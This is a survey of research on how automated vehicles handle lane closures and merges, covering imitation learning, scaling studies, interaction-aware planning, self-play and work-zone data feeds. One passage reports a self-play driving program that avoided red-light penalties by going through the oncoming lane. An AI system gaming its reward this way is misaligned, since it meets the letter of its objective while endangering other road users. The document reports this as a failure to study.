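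De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy based on experiment. During training they hid random subsets of the inputs, so that one network learned to act on any subset. They then ran it with different subsets and kept the one that scored best, or asked an expert to judge its choices. On the two control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to find the true causes. They acknowledged that they had tested this only in settings much simpler than real driving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed the narrower case in which the false cue is known to be the previous action, with a method that needs only recordings.

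Codevilla and colleagues found a false cue of this kind in city driving and called the result the inertia problem. If a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recorder saves ten frames a second, the car stays still in about 299 of the 300 frames. A network that also receives the car's speed can get nearly all of them right with the rule "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate". A network that learns this rule may never start again once it has stopped for any reason.

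They counted a test route as a success if the car reached its goal in time without a collision. The table shows the results for the same network trained on 10 and on 100 hours of driving, tested in a town with no other traffic.

| Test conditions | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Out of time, 10 h | Out of time, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
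| New weather | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and new weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

Extra training data improved results slightly in the new town but made them much worse when the weather was also new. Running out of time is only a rough sign of inertia, since a car can also time out because it is slow or lost. But Codevilla and colleagues also counted the runs in which the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out, and these became more common as the training data grew.

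The remedy was to make the network estimate the car's speed from the camera image while it learned to drive. This encouraged it to pick up visible reasons for moving or waiting, such as a green light or free space ahead. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still stopped permanently. At a lane closure, a car waiting in front of the cones for a gap has zero speed and no traffic light to signal when to go.

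A network can also learn false cues from the layout of a closure. If every closure in the training data has a warning sign, the network may learn to react to the sign and not to the cones. A later section describes a simulator test in which removing the sign alone made a model fail.

### ChauffeurNet and the missing recoveries

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, tried plain imitation on a large scale. For *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 26 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. Instead of camera images, the network received a plan view of the surroundings, 80 metres square, drawn by separate perception software. The view showed the map, the route and the traffic lights, with other road users drawn as boxes. The network used it to produce the car's path for the next two seconds.

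The recordings contained no collisions and hardly any recoveries. In simulation, the network trained by plain imitation kept its lane and stopped at signs, but it got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. DAgger would have required putting drivers into dangerous positions to collect corrections. Bansal and colleagues wanted to avoid this, so they created the missing examples artificially.

Bansal and colleagues moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve from the original start, through the new point, to the original end. The second half of each altered path showed the car returning to its lane. Some altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, and the researchers deliberately kept these. They added penalties to the training loss for leaving the road and for any overlap between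 the car's predicted position and another road user. They gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to weave.

The network was still being rewarded for imitating paths that ended in a crash, so in the final version Bansal and colleagues switched off the imitation reward in a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties. In all versions, they also withheld the car's past path from the network in half of the examples, so that it could not learn to stop at a stop sign merely because the car was already slowing down.

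They compared the versions in simulated situations, with 20 variations of each:

- **A parked car on the right of a two-way street.** The final version hit it in 10% of the runs. All the others, including those with altered paths and penalties but without the switched-off imitation, hit it about half the time. Some runs began so fast that perhaps no driver could have avoided the car.
- **A start off-centre and at an angle, before a bend.** Plain imitation never recovered. The final version always did, as did one that gave imitation half its usual weight throughout.
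- **A slow car ahead.** The final version had trouble in the two fastest approaches, where it tried to go round and grazed the left edge of the road. The version with half-weight imitation did better.

The gap between never recovering and always recovering is too large to be chance, even with only twenty runs. However, the final version was not best at everything. In an open-loop test that Bansal and colleagues ran on 10,000 recorded examples, plain imitation came closer to the human path than the final version did, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen the version that drove worse.

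The final version drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planners. It would have been poorly equipped for a freeway closure. Its view reached 64 metres (210 feet) ahead, about a third of the stopping distance at 65 mph, so they left highways out of the training data. The inputs they list include no layer for cones, and the penalty for leaving the road would not apply in a closed lane, which is still road. The altered paths, like Pomerleau's shifted images, taught the system only to return to its original lane, from at most about half a metre away. The parked-car test comes closer to a closure because the car had to leave the lane centre to pass an obstacle, but it returned to the same lane afterwards.

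### Larger data sets in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used small networks and, by later standards, modest amounts of data. Two companies have since tested larger networks and more data to look for scaling laws, which are formulas for how error falls as data, network size or computing power grows.

For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo used about 447,000 hours of driving, roughly 300 times as much as for ChauffeurNet, including construction zones and road closures. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues found that the error fell steadily, following a power law, as they used more computing power for training. As the error fell, results in closed-loop simulation improved too. This weakens the conclusion many people drew from the 2010s, that better imitation of recordings does little to improve actual driving.

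Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA reported a less encouraging result in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). They trained networks to predict a car's path directly from camera images, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data and lane changes 3%. With all 8,192 hours, the predicted position three seconds ahead was off by an average of 0.88 metres in lane keeping and 1.54 metres in lane changes. Predictions for lane changes also improved more slowly over the full range of data sizes.

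Naumann and colleagues estimated that more of the same data would help little. A further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of data, and a 5% improvement about 273,000. On their fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7%. A larger network helped much more, so the smaller network's capacity, and not only the amount of data, had been limiting accuracy. The larger network matched the smaller one's best overall accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data, and its best accuracy in lane changes with 1,815 hours, which was 78% less.

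In closed-loop tests, the distance the cars drove before leaving the road increased as the training data grew to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) says the study found steady gains in closed-loop tests too, but that is true only up to 256 hours. Naumann and colleagues attributed the plateau partly to cars drifting into situations absent from the recordings, the problem Ross and colleagues described, and suggested DAgger as one remedy.

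The two studies are hard to compare because Waymo's network received a processed description of the scene, while NVIDIA's was trained on real images and tested on simulated ones. NVIDIA's closed-loop test also covered just two highway scenes with little traffic. The simulator may partly explain the plateau in NVIDIA's results, although altering the training images to resemble the simulator's did not remove it.

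Together, these results suggest that compounding error is a real problem but can be reduced. They do not support the idea that more data makes a model worse, and the drop in performance that Codevilla and colleagues saw probably reflects their use of a single small town. False cues remain a concern. Naumann and colleagues deliberately withheld the car's past path because it can predict the future so well that the network neglects the image. Waymo's model received five seconds of history and still improved in closed-loop tests, so history does not necessarily ruin a model at that scale.

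Scale has done least to solve the problem of rarity. At the invented rate of 0.05%, NVIDIA's data would hold about 4 hours of closures and Waymo's about 224. A model would have far more to learn from in Waymo's data, but closures would account for the same share of the average error. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need unusually large amounts of data for their size because it takes so many examples to cover uncommon kinds of driving.

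### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement

A large model might not need to train on many closures. A closure consists of things that are common elsewhere: objects to avoid, a lane change, a line of cars moving over, a gap in the next lane. A model that can handle each of these could combine those skills at a closure it has never met, as a person does in an unfamiliar city. The larger NVIDIA network's progress in lane changes fits this view. So does a robotics study by Lin and colleagues, summarised in *DriveVLA-W0*, in which training with a wider variety of objects and surroundings steadily improved performance in situations new to the robots.

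Lane closures are difficult because the painted lines and the cones conflict. A model learns from ordinary driving to follow lines and avoid obstacles, but it gets little evidence about which should take priority.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) offers evidence on how well models recombine what they have learned. It tested them on pairs of routes in CARLA that differed in one respect, such as an unfamiliar obstacle in place of a familiar one. Some routes had a cone in a neighbouring lane, where the right response was to drive on, to check whether a model had simply learned to change lanes whenever it saw a cone. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. Among the four strongest, performance dropped most on routes that required behaviour rare in the training data, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

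General knowledge from images and text did not reliably prevent the drop in performance. The success rate of SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, fell from 79% to 55%. Orion, another model with a language component, lost the least of the seven, but it had succeeded on only 52% of the familiar routes.

All seven models were trained in CARLA, which has a small set of objects and scenes, so they had far less variety to recombine than a model trained on Waymo's recordings. The altered routes were drivable. A rule-based program completed 95% of them, though it received the exact position of every object and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to cover the new situations.

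## Since 2010: merging into moving traffic where a lane ends

A lane that ends is hard for a self-driving car to handle even when the sensors detect the end half a mile ahead and the map also shows it. The car has to move into the next lane before a fixed point, and whether it can depends partly on what other drivers do. If it misses a gap, it may reach the end of the lane before another opens, whereas in an ordinary lane change it could wait for a later one.

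### How many gaps are long enough

Traffic engineers describe merging with a gap-acceptance model. The merging driver compares each headway, the time between one vehicle passing a point and the next, with a minimum of τ seconds and takes the first that is long enough. If vehicles arrive at random at an average rate of q per second, the headways follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption in traffic theory according to *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025). The share of gaps that reach τ is then

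P = e^(−qτ)

At 1,500 vehicles an hour, q is 0.417 and the average headway is 2.4 seconds. If the driver needs 4 seconds, P is e^(−1.67), or about 19%.

A car moving at the same speed as the traffic stays beside the same gap. It has a 19% chance of already having 2 seconds clear in front and 2 behind. Otherwise it must change speed to reach a better position. If it slows to 55 mph beside traffic doing 65, only about four vehicles will pass it between the first warning sign and the taper.

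If the car stops at the taper, gaps pass it much faster, but it needs longer ones. Accelerating to 65 mph at a brisk 3 metres per second squared takes nearly 10 seconds and puts the car 4.8 seconds behind where it would be at full speed. The gap must therefore be about 7 seconds long if the next driver is to stay 2 seconds behind without braking. The average wait for a gap of τ seconds is

W = (e^(qτ) − 1)/q − τ

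| Vehicles per hour | Average headway | Gaps of 4 s or more, random arrivals | Gaps of 4 s or more, no headway under 1 s | Average wait for a 7 s gap, random arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 s | 33% | 32% | 15 s |
| 1,500 | 2.4 s | 19% | 12% | 35 s |
| 2,000 | 1.8 s | 11% | 2% | 79 s |

Real headways are not exponential. At 1,500 vehicles an hour, the formula puts 19% of them below half a second, or less than 48 feet from one front bumper to the next at 65 mph, and few drivers follow that closely. If everyone keeps at least 1 second apart and the average headway stays the same, there are also fewer long gaps, as the fourth column shows. Slow trucks and traffic signals, by contrast, bunch vehicles together and leave long openings between the bunches.

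In a dense, slow queue almost no gap is 4 seconds long, so a car that requires one may have to wait until the queue clears. Human drivers merge sooner because another driver makes room for them.

### The frozen robot

A planner that only waits for long gaps ignores that other drivers may react to the car. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the result for a robot moving through a crowd, which they called the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings became complex enough, the planner rated every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stopped or made needless evasive moves.

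Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot can freeze even with a perfect forecast of every individual path. Other researchers had tried to prevent freezing by making individual forecasts more precise, because when a planner forecasts each pedestrian separately, its uncertainty grows with time until the areas where people might be cover the whole floor. But people walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder leave no opening even if the forecast is perfect, although they would step aside for someone coming the other way. The same applies to a line of cars 1.5 seconds apart. If every driver holds their speed, a car that needs a 4-second gap cannot merge, however accurate the forecast.

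Trautman's remedy was to forecast the robot's path and everyone else's together, giving a low probability to combinations in which they come too close. The robot then follows its own part of a likely combination, which may include people making room. He tested several planners in 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. A planner that didn't account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best one that did. At densities of nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control.

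These results support modelling cooperation, but the stakes in a dining hall are low. A walking person who notices the robot late can still stop within a step or two, while a driver at 65 mph needs several hundred feet.

### Planning for the other driver's reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied a related idea to cars. Their planner chooses the car's actions, u_R, to maximise

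R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

Here x is the current situation, R_R scores the outcome for the automated car, and u_H* is the human driver's expected response to its actions. The planner calculates that response by assuming that the driver is maximising a reward of their own. The researchers estimated this reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain recorded behaviour.

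A poster by Sadigh and colleagues compares two ways of planning a lane change. A planner that treats the human's car as a moving obstacle merges behind it, while one that models the driver's reaction merges in front and relies on the driver to brake. Merging in front came out of the optimisation, and nobody programmed it. A user study suggested that the car could get people to respond as intended.

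This avoids freezing, but safety now depends on predicting the driver's response correctly. If the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, the plan that gains the most time may also be the most dangerous. Sadigh and colleagues addressed part of this problem in companion work by adding a reward for reducing uncertainty about the driver. For example, before it commits to merging, a car can edge towards the next lane and observe whether the driver behind eases off. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) covers both ideas.

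*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the model as a leader–follower game, in which the automated car acts and the human responds. At a lane end, though, the human may act first by closing the gap to keep the car out. Other drivers react to a merging car by changing lanes, which many earlier models left out. Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024) studied this reaction in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*. They surveyed 50,000 US on-ramps, chose eight representative ones, and recorded traffic there with roadside lidar. They used the recordings to set the payoffs in two models of whether the driver changes lanes or stays in lane. Both models could reproduce either choice.

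A planner can also keep a fallback in case its forecast is wrong. In a roundabout example from *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the planner estimated a 62.6% probability that a circulating car would exit. It kept accelerating for the next half second only because it could still stop in time if the other car stayed in the roundabout. At a lane end, the car loses this fallback as it nears the cones, which is another reason to start early.

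### Learning from recorded merges

To predict how drivers react, researchers need recordings that show both the merging car and the cars around it. Sensors on a single car often miss some of the surrounding cars, so Zhan and colleagues filmed from drones and fixed traffic cameras to build the INTERACTION data set. Its recordings of two merging sites cover 10,933 vehicles over about 133 minutes. About 95% of the vehicles were at a site in China, and the rest were on a German city street. At both sites two lanes merge into one and drivers take turns. The Chinese site also has a stretch where three lanes become two and drivers have to force their way across.

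Zhan and colleagues counted two moving vehicles as interacting if, at their current speeds, they would reach the same point within 3 seconds of each other. By this measure, the data set has more close encounters than two earlier traffic data sets. However, Zhan and colleagues demonstrated most of its uses with data from a busy American roundabout, so those results provide little evidence about merging.

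*The exiD Dataset*, by Moers, Vater and colleagues, covers faster traffic at entries and exits of the German autobahn. It has more than 16 hours of video from seven locations, four of them without a speed limit, according to *exiD (LevelX)*, Tactics2D's software guide to the data. *Unraveling Spatial-Temporal Patterns and Heterogeneity of Merging Behavior* (2024) found eight distinct merging patterns in these recordings. A model that learns a single average merge may therefore merge in a way that few drivers would.

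One way to use such data is to fit a simple driver model to it. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) started from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front. The paper estimated the formula's parameters from 87 vehicles in 15 merging scenes from INTERACTION, rather than using standard values, and compared the fitted model's paths with the recorded ones. A fitted formula is easy to inspect, but it can only represent behaviour that its parameters allow for.

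Recordings are less useful for testing a planner, because the recorded drivers can't react to a new car. If a test car moves into a 2-second gap, the car behind moves exactly as recorded and may hit the test car. A planner that relies on other drivers to cooperate will therefore look dangerous, and one that waits for a long gap will look safe. Zhan and colleagues warn that replayed traffic suits cases in which the other vehicles would not have reacted anyway. Testing merges requires simulated drivers that respond, as in Bench2Drive. A later section covers its merging scores.

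### Self-play

A simulator with responsive traffic still needs a model of the other drivers. In self-play, one program drives every vehicle, so the other drivers improve as it does. The program learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting towards those that earn more reward.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained simulated drivers through self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. Each driver earned reward for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and lost reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. The weights on these rewards varied from driver to driver, so some drove cautiously and others aggressively. Drivers could observe the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their destinations or reward weights. Training covered 1.6 billion km and used no human driving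 data.

Simulated experience, like recordings, consists mostly of ordinary driving, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those in which an action had turned out clearly better or worse than expected. This gives more weight to difficult moments without anyone labeling them.

The program learned to take turns at merges. In one test, an obstruction forced traffic from several highway lanes into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, only those starting on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars from the left lane sometimes got through too, and after 100 billion, or about 90 million km of driving, all the cars did so reliably. In another test, road closures forced three streams of traffic into one, and every car got through reliably only after the full trillion steps.

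Every car in the highway test used the same program, so they may have followed shared conventions about who goes first that human drivers don't. The program also beat the best earlier systems on three outside benchmarks. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and the program's fault. The other cars in those scenes mostly used versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that brakes for whatever is in front. That is a better test than driving among copies of itself, but the formula doesn't represent drivers who refuse out of annoyance to let someone in.

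Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only in simulation and largely left out perception. The program received the positions of obstacles directly and did not have to recognise a line of cones.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adds perception to self-play. It first trained a program by self-play with exact positions, then used that program as the expert in DAgger to teach a second one that works from simulated camera images. This method reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than using reinforcement learning alone to learn from images.

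It is unclear how much of Gigaflow's success comes from self-play. *CaRL* (2025) reports that its planner scored 93.1 on nuPlan, one of the three benchmarks, compared with Gigaflow's 93.8. The planner used the same learning algorithm with simpler rewards and about a thousandth of the data. The researchers still consider self-play a useful addition for handling varied traffic.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a less successful attempt in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained two smaller programs on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to drive a real car. On one set of CARLA routes, the programs had driving scores of 30 and 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The programs had trained on far less simulated driving than Gigaflow, and never on CARLA's maps, so their lower scores do not show that self-play fails in general.

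Some of the failures are still relevant to merging. When the car pulled out to pass another vehicle and met oncoming traffic, both cars braked and neither moved again. Self-play had not removed the freezing problem when the other driver followed different rules. In other runs, the car avoided a red light by driving through the oncoming lane, because the simulated stop line covered only the car's own lane and there was no penalty for going around it. At a lane closure, the car could learn a similar workaround if the reward did not penalize crossing one edge of the closed area.

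Several groups now add human behaviour to self-play. According to *SPACeR* (2025), programs trained only for reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. Its method rewards a program for behaving like a model trained on human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use a small amount of recorded human driving for the same purpose.

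### Merging early, merging late, and whose turn it is

A car can merge as soon as it finds a gap or carry on to the end of the lane. *Analytical Formulation* describes the trade-off for a car joining from a ramp. A car that merges early is still moving slowly, and the speed difference may force others to brake. Merging later at a higher speed disturbs traffic less, but the car needs a longer gap and has passed up earlier ones. Where a through lane ends, the car is already at traffic speed, so this reason to wait mostly disappears. In light traffic, an early attempt leaves more time to try again.

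In a slow queue, the advantage of late merging is that it shortens the line. Two hundred vehicles at 25 feet each form a queue 5,000 feet long in one lane, which nearly reaches the farthest warning sign. If they fill both lanes up to the taper and then take turns, which is called a zipper merge, the queue is half as long. A system that always merges early will stop beside the queue with empty lane in front of it, but if it always merges late, it will drive past waiting drivers who may not let it in.

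Courtesy, law and progress can conflict when drivers merge. In Australia, where two lines of traffic merge with no lane markings between them, the driver behind must give way to the vehicle ahead. This rule is clear when one car leads by a length, but not when the two are almost level. A driver who must give way can't lawfully count on others to brake, yet in dense traffic a merge may be impossible unless someone does. Drivers in the open lane can be too courteous, since a zipper merge keeps moving if they let in one car, but everyone behind is held up if they let in five.

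Designers have to decide how the software resolves these conflicts. In Sadigh and colleagues' planner, the outcome depends on how much weight the car's reward gives to delaying the other driver. Gigaflow's users can change the reward weights after training to make the same program more cautious or more assertive. Neither study establishes which settings human drivers would accept at a real lane closure.

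### A Tesla on Queensland roads

A road test in Australia shows how a zipper merge can go wrong. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes daily driving in Queensland in a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system. Zheng, a professor at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues recorded more than 500 events in just over 100 days, including some in which the driver had to intervene and others that revealed an important limitation in how the system interpreted the road. Every trip needed at least one intervention.

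In one incident at a zipper merge, neither the Tesla nor the other vehicle slowed down, and Zheng had to step in quickly. This is the opposite of the standoff in Sisask and colleagues' simulation, where both cars gave way. Zheng doesn't say whether the software predicted that the other driver would yield or miscalculated where the two cars would meet.

Zheng reports that the car drove smoothly and precisely in many cases, and that most of the problems arose in everyday situations rather than rare ones. He argues for clearer markings and more consistent signs. Queensland's transport department sponsors his university post. His article, published as opinion in July 2026, covers one vehicle in one state and does not give the distance driven or the number of merges attempted. The 500 events therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate for merging or to compare the car with human drivers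 on the same roads.

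## Since 2017: publishing road closures for vehicles to read

Merging early is easier, but a car's cameras may not detect the cones at a closure until the car is a few hundred feet away. The agency that approved the closure usually knows about it beforehand. Caltrans enters about 50,000 lane-closure requests a month in its own system, according to the Institute of Transportation Engineers' survey of road agencies and equipment suppliers, *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results* (2025). A vehicle able to read such records could change lanes early, choose another exit or avoid the road.

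### The Work Zone Data Exchange

Many agencies already kept closure records in the 2010s, but they had no common format. According to the U.S. DOT page *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)*, this made the data difficult and costly for carmakers and navigation companies to use across state lines. Better access to work-zone data was among the top needs identified in the department's initiative on data for automated vehicles. The Federal Highway Administration and the department's office for intelligent transportation systems led the early work on WZDx, a shared format, and agencies and data users joined voluntarily. They took inspiration from the General Transit Feed Specification, the common format for bus and train timetables.

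Caltrans dates version 1.1 to September 2018. A working group set up in 2019 wrote the later versions, ending with 4.2 in February 2023. ITE then turned the format into a formal standard, Connected Work Zones, published in 2025. Colorado was the first to switch its feed to the new standard, followed by Massachusetts and Illinois, according to *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026), from U.S. DOT's Volpe research centre.

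Several organisations handle a closure record before a vehicle can use it. In Colorado, contractors tell the staff of a traffic management centre what they are doing, and the staff update the planned event. In Florida, contractors submit a closure for approval, activate it in the system when they close the lane, and remove it when they finish. The agency's software then writes the current closures into a feed. The Work Zone Data Working Group's *Creating a WZDx Feed* describes the feed as a single file that lists work zones in GeoJSON, a common text format for map data. Mapping companies and vehicle fleets download the file and send the data to their vehicles.

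The table shows an invented record for a night closure, with the format's field names put into plain words.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Road and direction | Route 9, northbound |
| Place | A line of coordinates along the road, 1.5 miles long |
| Start | 9:00 pm, estimated |
| End | 5:00 am, estimated |
| Lanes | Left open, middle open, right closed |
| Workers present | Not confirmed |
| Last update | 2:10 pm |

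An estimated time comes from the plan, while a confirmed time means a person or device has checked it. The worker field is hard to fill in. Colorado told ITE that it had no way to detect active workers in real time.

Suppose traffic is light and the crew sets out its cones at 8:20 pm, 40 minutes early. Until someone corrects the record, a car that arrives at 8:30 pm will find the right lane listed as open for another half hour. If 1,500 vehicles an hour use that lane, 1,000 of them will reach the cones before the listed start. Software can allow for this by treating any estimated start as uncertain by an hour or so, but some cars will then leave an open lane early.

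Even a prompt correction takes time to reach the car. Caltrans told ITE that its feed updates one to two minutes after someone changes the closure information, although it described its use of the format as a pilot. A fleet that downloads the feed every five minutes could be seven minutes behind, and a car at 65 mph covers 7.6 miles in that time. Downloading more often puts more load on both the publisher's and the fleet's systems, so Colorado has asked for a version of the standard that sends out changes as they happen.

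The crew may also move the cones during the night. If it reopens the first half mile, a car that relies on the old record merges earlier than necessary, which does little harm. If it extends the closure 1,000 feet back towards approaching traffic, cars reach the taper about 10 seconds sooner than the record indicates, and a car that planned to merge within those 1,000 feet will reach the cones before it merges.

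### How complete and how accurate the feeds are

The department's registry held 40 active feeds in June 2026, according to the U.S. DOT Volpe Center. That number gives little indication of how much of the road network the feeds cover. An undated list on U.S. DOT's page names 25 jurisdictions, including states, two counties, a turnpike and the National Park Service. Wisconsin's feed covers closures on state highways but not local roads.

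The Volpe team monitors the feeds for systemic errors and departures from the format. These checks can catch a malformed record, but someone has to compare the record with the road to find a wrong start time. When ITE asked how agencies keep their data accurate, Colorado and California described their procedures but gave no error rates. Caltrans's difficulties included getting timely updates from every work zone and training staff and contractors to enter closures correctly, so the speed of its feed matters less than how soon someone at the roadside reports a change.

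Some errors arise inside the agency. Virginia's transport department has two closure systems that require staff to enter the same data twice, according to *Improving the Quality and Useability of Planned and Active Work Zone Data*, a project page of the state's transport research council. The data then appears differently across the other data sets those systems feed. The council aims to finish its work on data quality in February 2028. Colorado sometimes knows only where a closure starts and ends. It used to publish these as separate points, because a straight line between them might not follow the road, but the 2025 standard dropped that option.

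### Arrow boards and cones that report their position

Equipment at the work site can correct a closure record automatically. A connected arrow board uses a satellite receiver and a radio link to report its location and whether its lamps are on. Colorado uses these reports to correct the location of planned closures and to keep a record open when the board stays lit past the scheduled end. For work that moves along the road, the state uses the positions of the crew's vehicles, including driverless trucks that carry crash cushions.

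Colorado typically has about 150 work zones in place at once, and only a limited number have such equipment. The state's software also cannot reliably match a device to its closure. It infers the match from the device's location, the time and other properties, which Colorado said had added "a lot of complexity and uncertainty". If two crews are working half a mile apart, for instance, the software could match one crew's arrow board to the other's closure and change the recorded location of the wrong closure.

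A location marker is a smaller device that reports one point, such as the start or end of a work zone. A crew can publish a taper's actual position by fixing one marker to its first cone and another to its last. Florida's designers can specify markers for both ends of a project if they have permission. Many of the state's major sites have arrow boards, but the boards were not supplying data to its feeds at the end of 2025. Ver-Mac, a manufacturer that sells satellite beacons for work zones, told ITE that its updates take less than a minute.

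Markers are better at showing where a closure begins than which lane it affects, because an ordinary satellite receiver can be off by several metres, enough to place a marker in the wrong lane. Information about the affected lane has to come from the plan, the crew, or the direction of the arrow on a connected board.

A chapter on five agencies' experience in the National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) concludes that combining device data with the exchange format improves accuracy because the feed then covers both planned and active work. That is plausible for sites with devices, but a short job by two workers with a pickup truck is less likely to have any.

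### Federal trials of cooperative driving

In cooperative driving automation, vehicles and roadside equipment exchange messages by radio. FHWA tested this on a two-lane road with one lane closed. Traffic in both directions took turns using the open lane, directed by a timed traffic light instead of a worker with a flag. The test car ran CARMA, FHWA's research software for automated driving.

As the car approached the work zone, it sent a request through a roadside radio unit to a server. The server held the work zone's layout, which staff had entered in an online tool based on the exchange format. It replied with the closed lane, the path to follow and a lower speed limit, and the car updated its stored map to match. The traffic light broadcast its current phase and the time until the next one.

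In every run, the messages arrived correctly, and the car obeyed the light and drove through the work zone. It drove at 20 mph, slowing to 15 mph inside the zone. The trial shows that an accurate database record can be sent to a car's map and change the car's path. However, the layout in the database was correct, so the trial did not test what the car would do if the crew had moved the cones.

Two other FHWA studies tested people. One, *Effects of Work Zone Infrastructure on Transitioning From Automated to Manual Driving* (2024), had 88 drivers use a car with Level 2 driver assistance on a closed runway in Texas. Each drove at about 50 mph past two lane closures, once with a message on a small screen and once without. The message appeared either 312 or 1,640 feet before the first warning sign. It announced a work zone and in some cases also gave the distance and the direction in which to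 merge. The researchers simulated the radio link by triggering the messages based on the car's position.

With a message, drivers switched off the assistance an average of 1,230 feet before the closure, compared with 803 feet without one. At their speed, that gave them about 17 seconds instead of 11. They also moved into the open lane 440 feet earlier. They looked at the screen for 0.7 seconds longer and at the three warning signs for 0.7 seconds less. Drivers who received the message at the longer distance waited an average of 27 seconds before taking over, so sending it earlier did not make them respond equally early.

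The gain might be smaller on a real freeway, where drivers can see an arrow board from more than a mile away. The researchers left the board out of the test because participants might have ignored the screen with one in view. They had also told participants to take control in the work zone, so the test shows when attentive people acted on that instruction. It doesn't show whether a distracted driver would have reacted at all.

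FHWA's *Lane-Change Response to Infrastructure Warning About Lane Closure* (2025) used a driving simulator to test an unplanned closure in which police cars and an ambulance blocked the right lane. Half of the 96 participants drove manually and half had simulated Level 3 automation. About a mile and a half before the closure, they received a warning from an overhead electronic sign, a dashboard alert, or both. The dashboard alert alone had no effect. Drivers who received both warnings changed lanes more slowly and with steadier steering than those who saw only the sign, but they also tended to pull in ahead of a group of other cars, which the researchers considered a possible sign of aggressive driving. The finer differences are weak evidence because each of the 12 combinations of conditions had only eight participants.

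The simulated system did not slow down or change lanes in response to a message that the right lane was closed. It merged at the start of the taper, as programmed, so the message gave it no extra time to merge. About 65% of the participants with automation switched it off just before or during the lane change, and some said they had expected it to merge sooner.

### Learning from the first vehicle to arrive

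A company with many vehicles on the same roads can collect closure data itself. *Navigating construction* describes how Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, does this. When a truck detects a new work zone, it stops relying on the stored map and follows the lane markings. It then updates the map and sends the change to the other trucks. Kodiak's maps have relatively little detail, so the files are small enough to send by radio while the trucks are on the road.

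This undated account comes from Kodiak itself and gives no success rates. The accompanying video shows a truck passing smoothly through a closure with old paint dots in the middle of its lane, but other Kodiak trucks had already been there and the truck had an updated map. The first truck to reach a closure has a harder task because it falls back on lane markings, and Kodiak notes that crews often paint new lines without covering the old ones.

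How much the other trucks benefit depends on how often a fleet vehicle passes the closure. If one vehicle in 1,000 belongs to the fleet and the road carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, a fleet vehicle passes every 40 minutes on average. That is frequent enough for a month-long closure, but during an eight-hour night closure whose cones move twice, the map may be out of date for part of the night. A mistake by the first vehicle also spreads to the rest. If the shared map routes every vehicle onto another road, none will be there to detect when the lane reopens. Boss had the same problem in the Urban Challenge and had to return occasionally to check.

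### Objections to relying on published closures

A crash or a fallen load can close a lane before anyone enters a record, so the car must be able to handle a closure without help. Supporters of data feeds can reply that somebody usually reports such a closure within minutes, so a feed could still help later vehicles. The work-zone format has been a poor fit for these closures. Colorado asked ITE whether the standard would support road closures unrelated to work zones. In July 2026 the Volpe Center expected new specifications for incidents and weather to appear that autumn.

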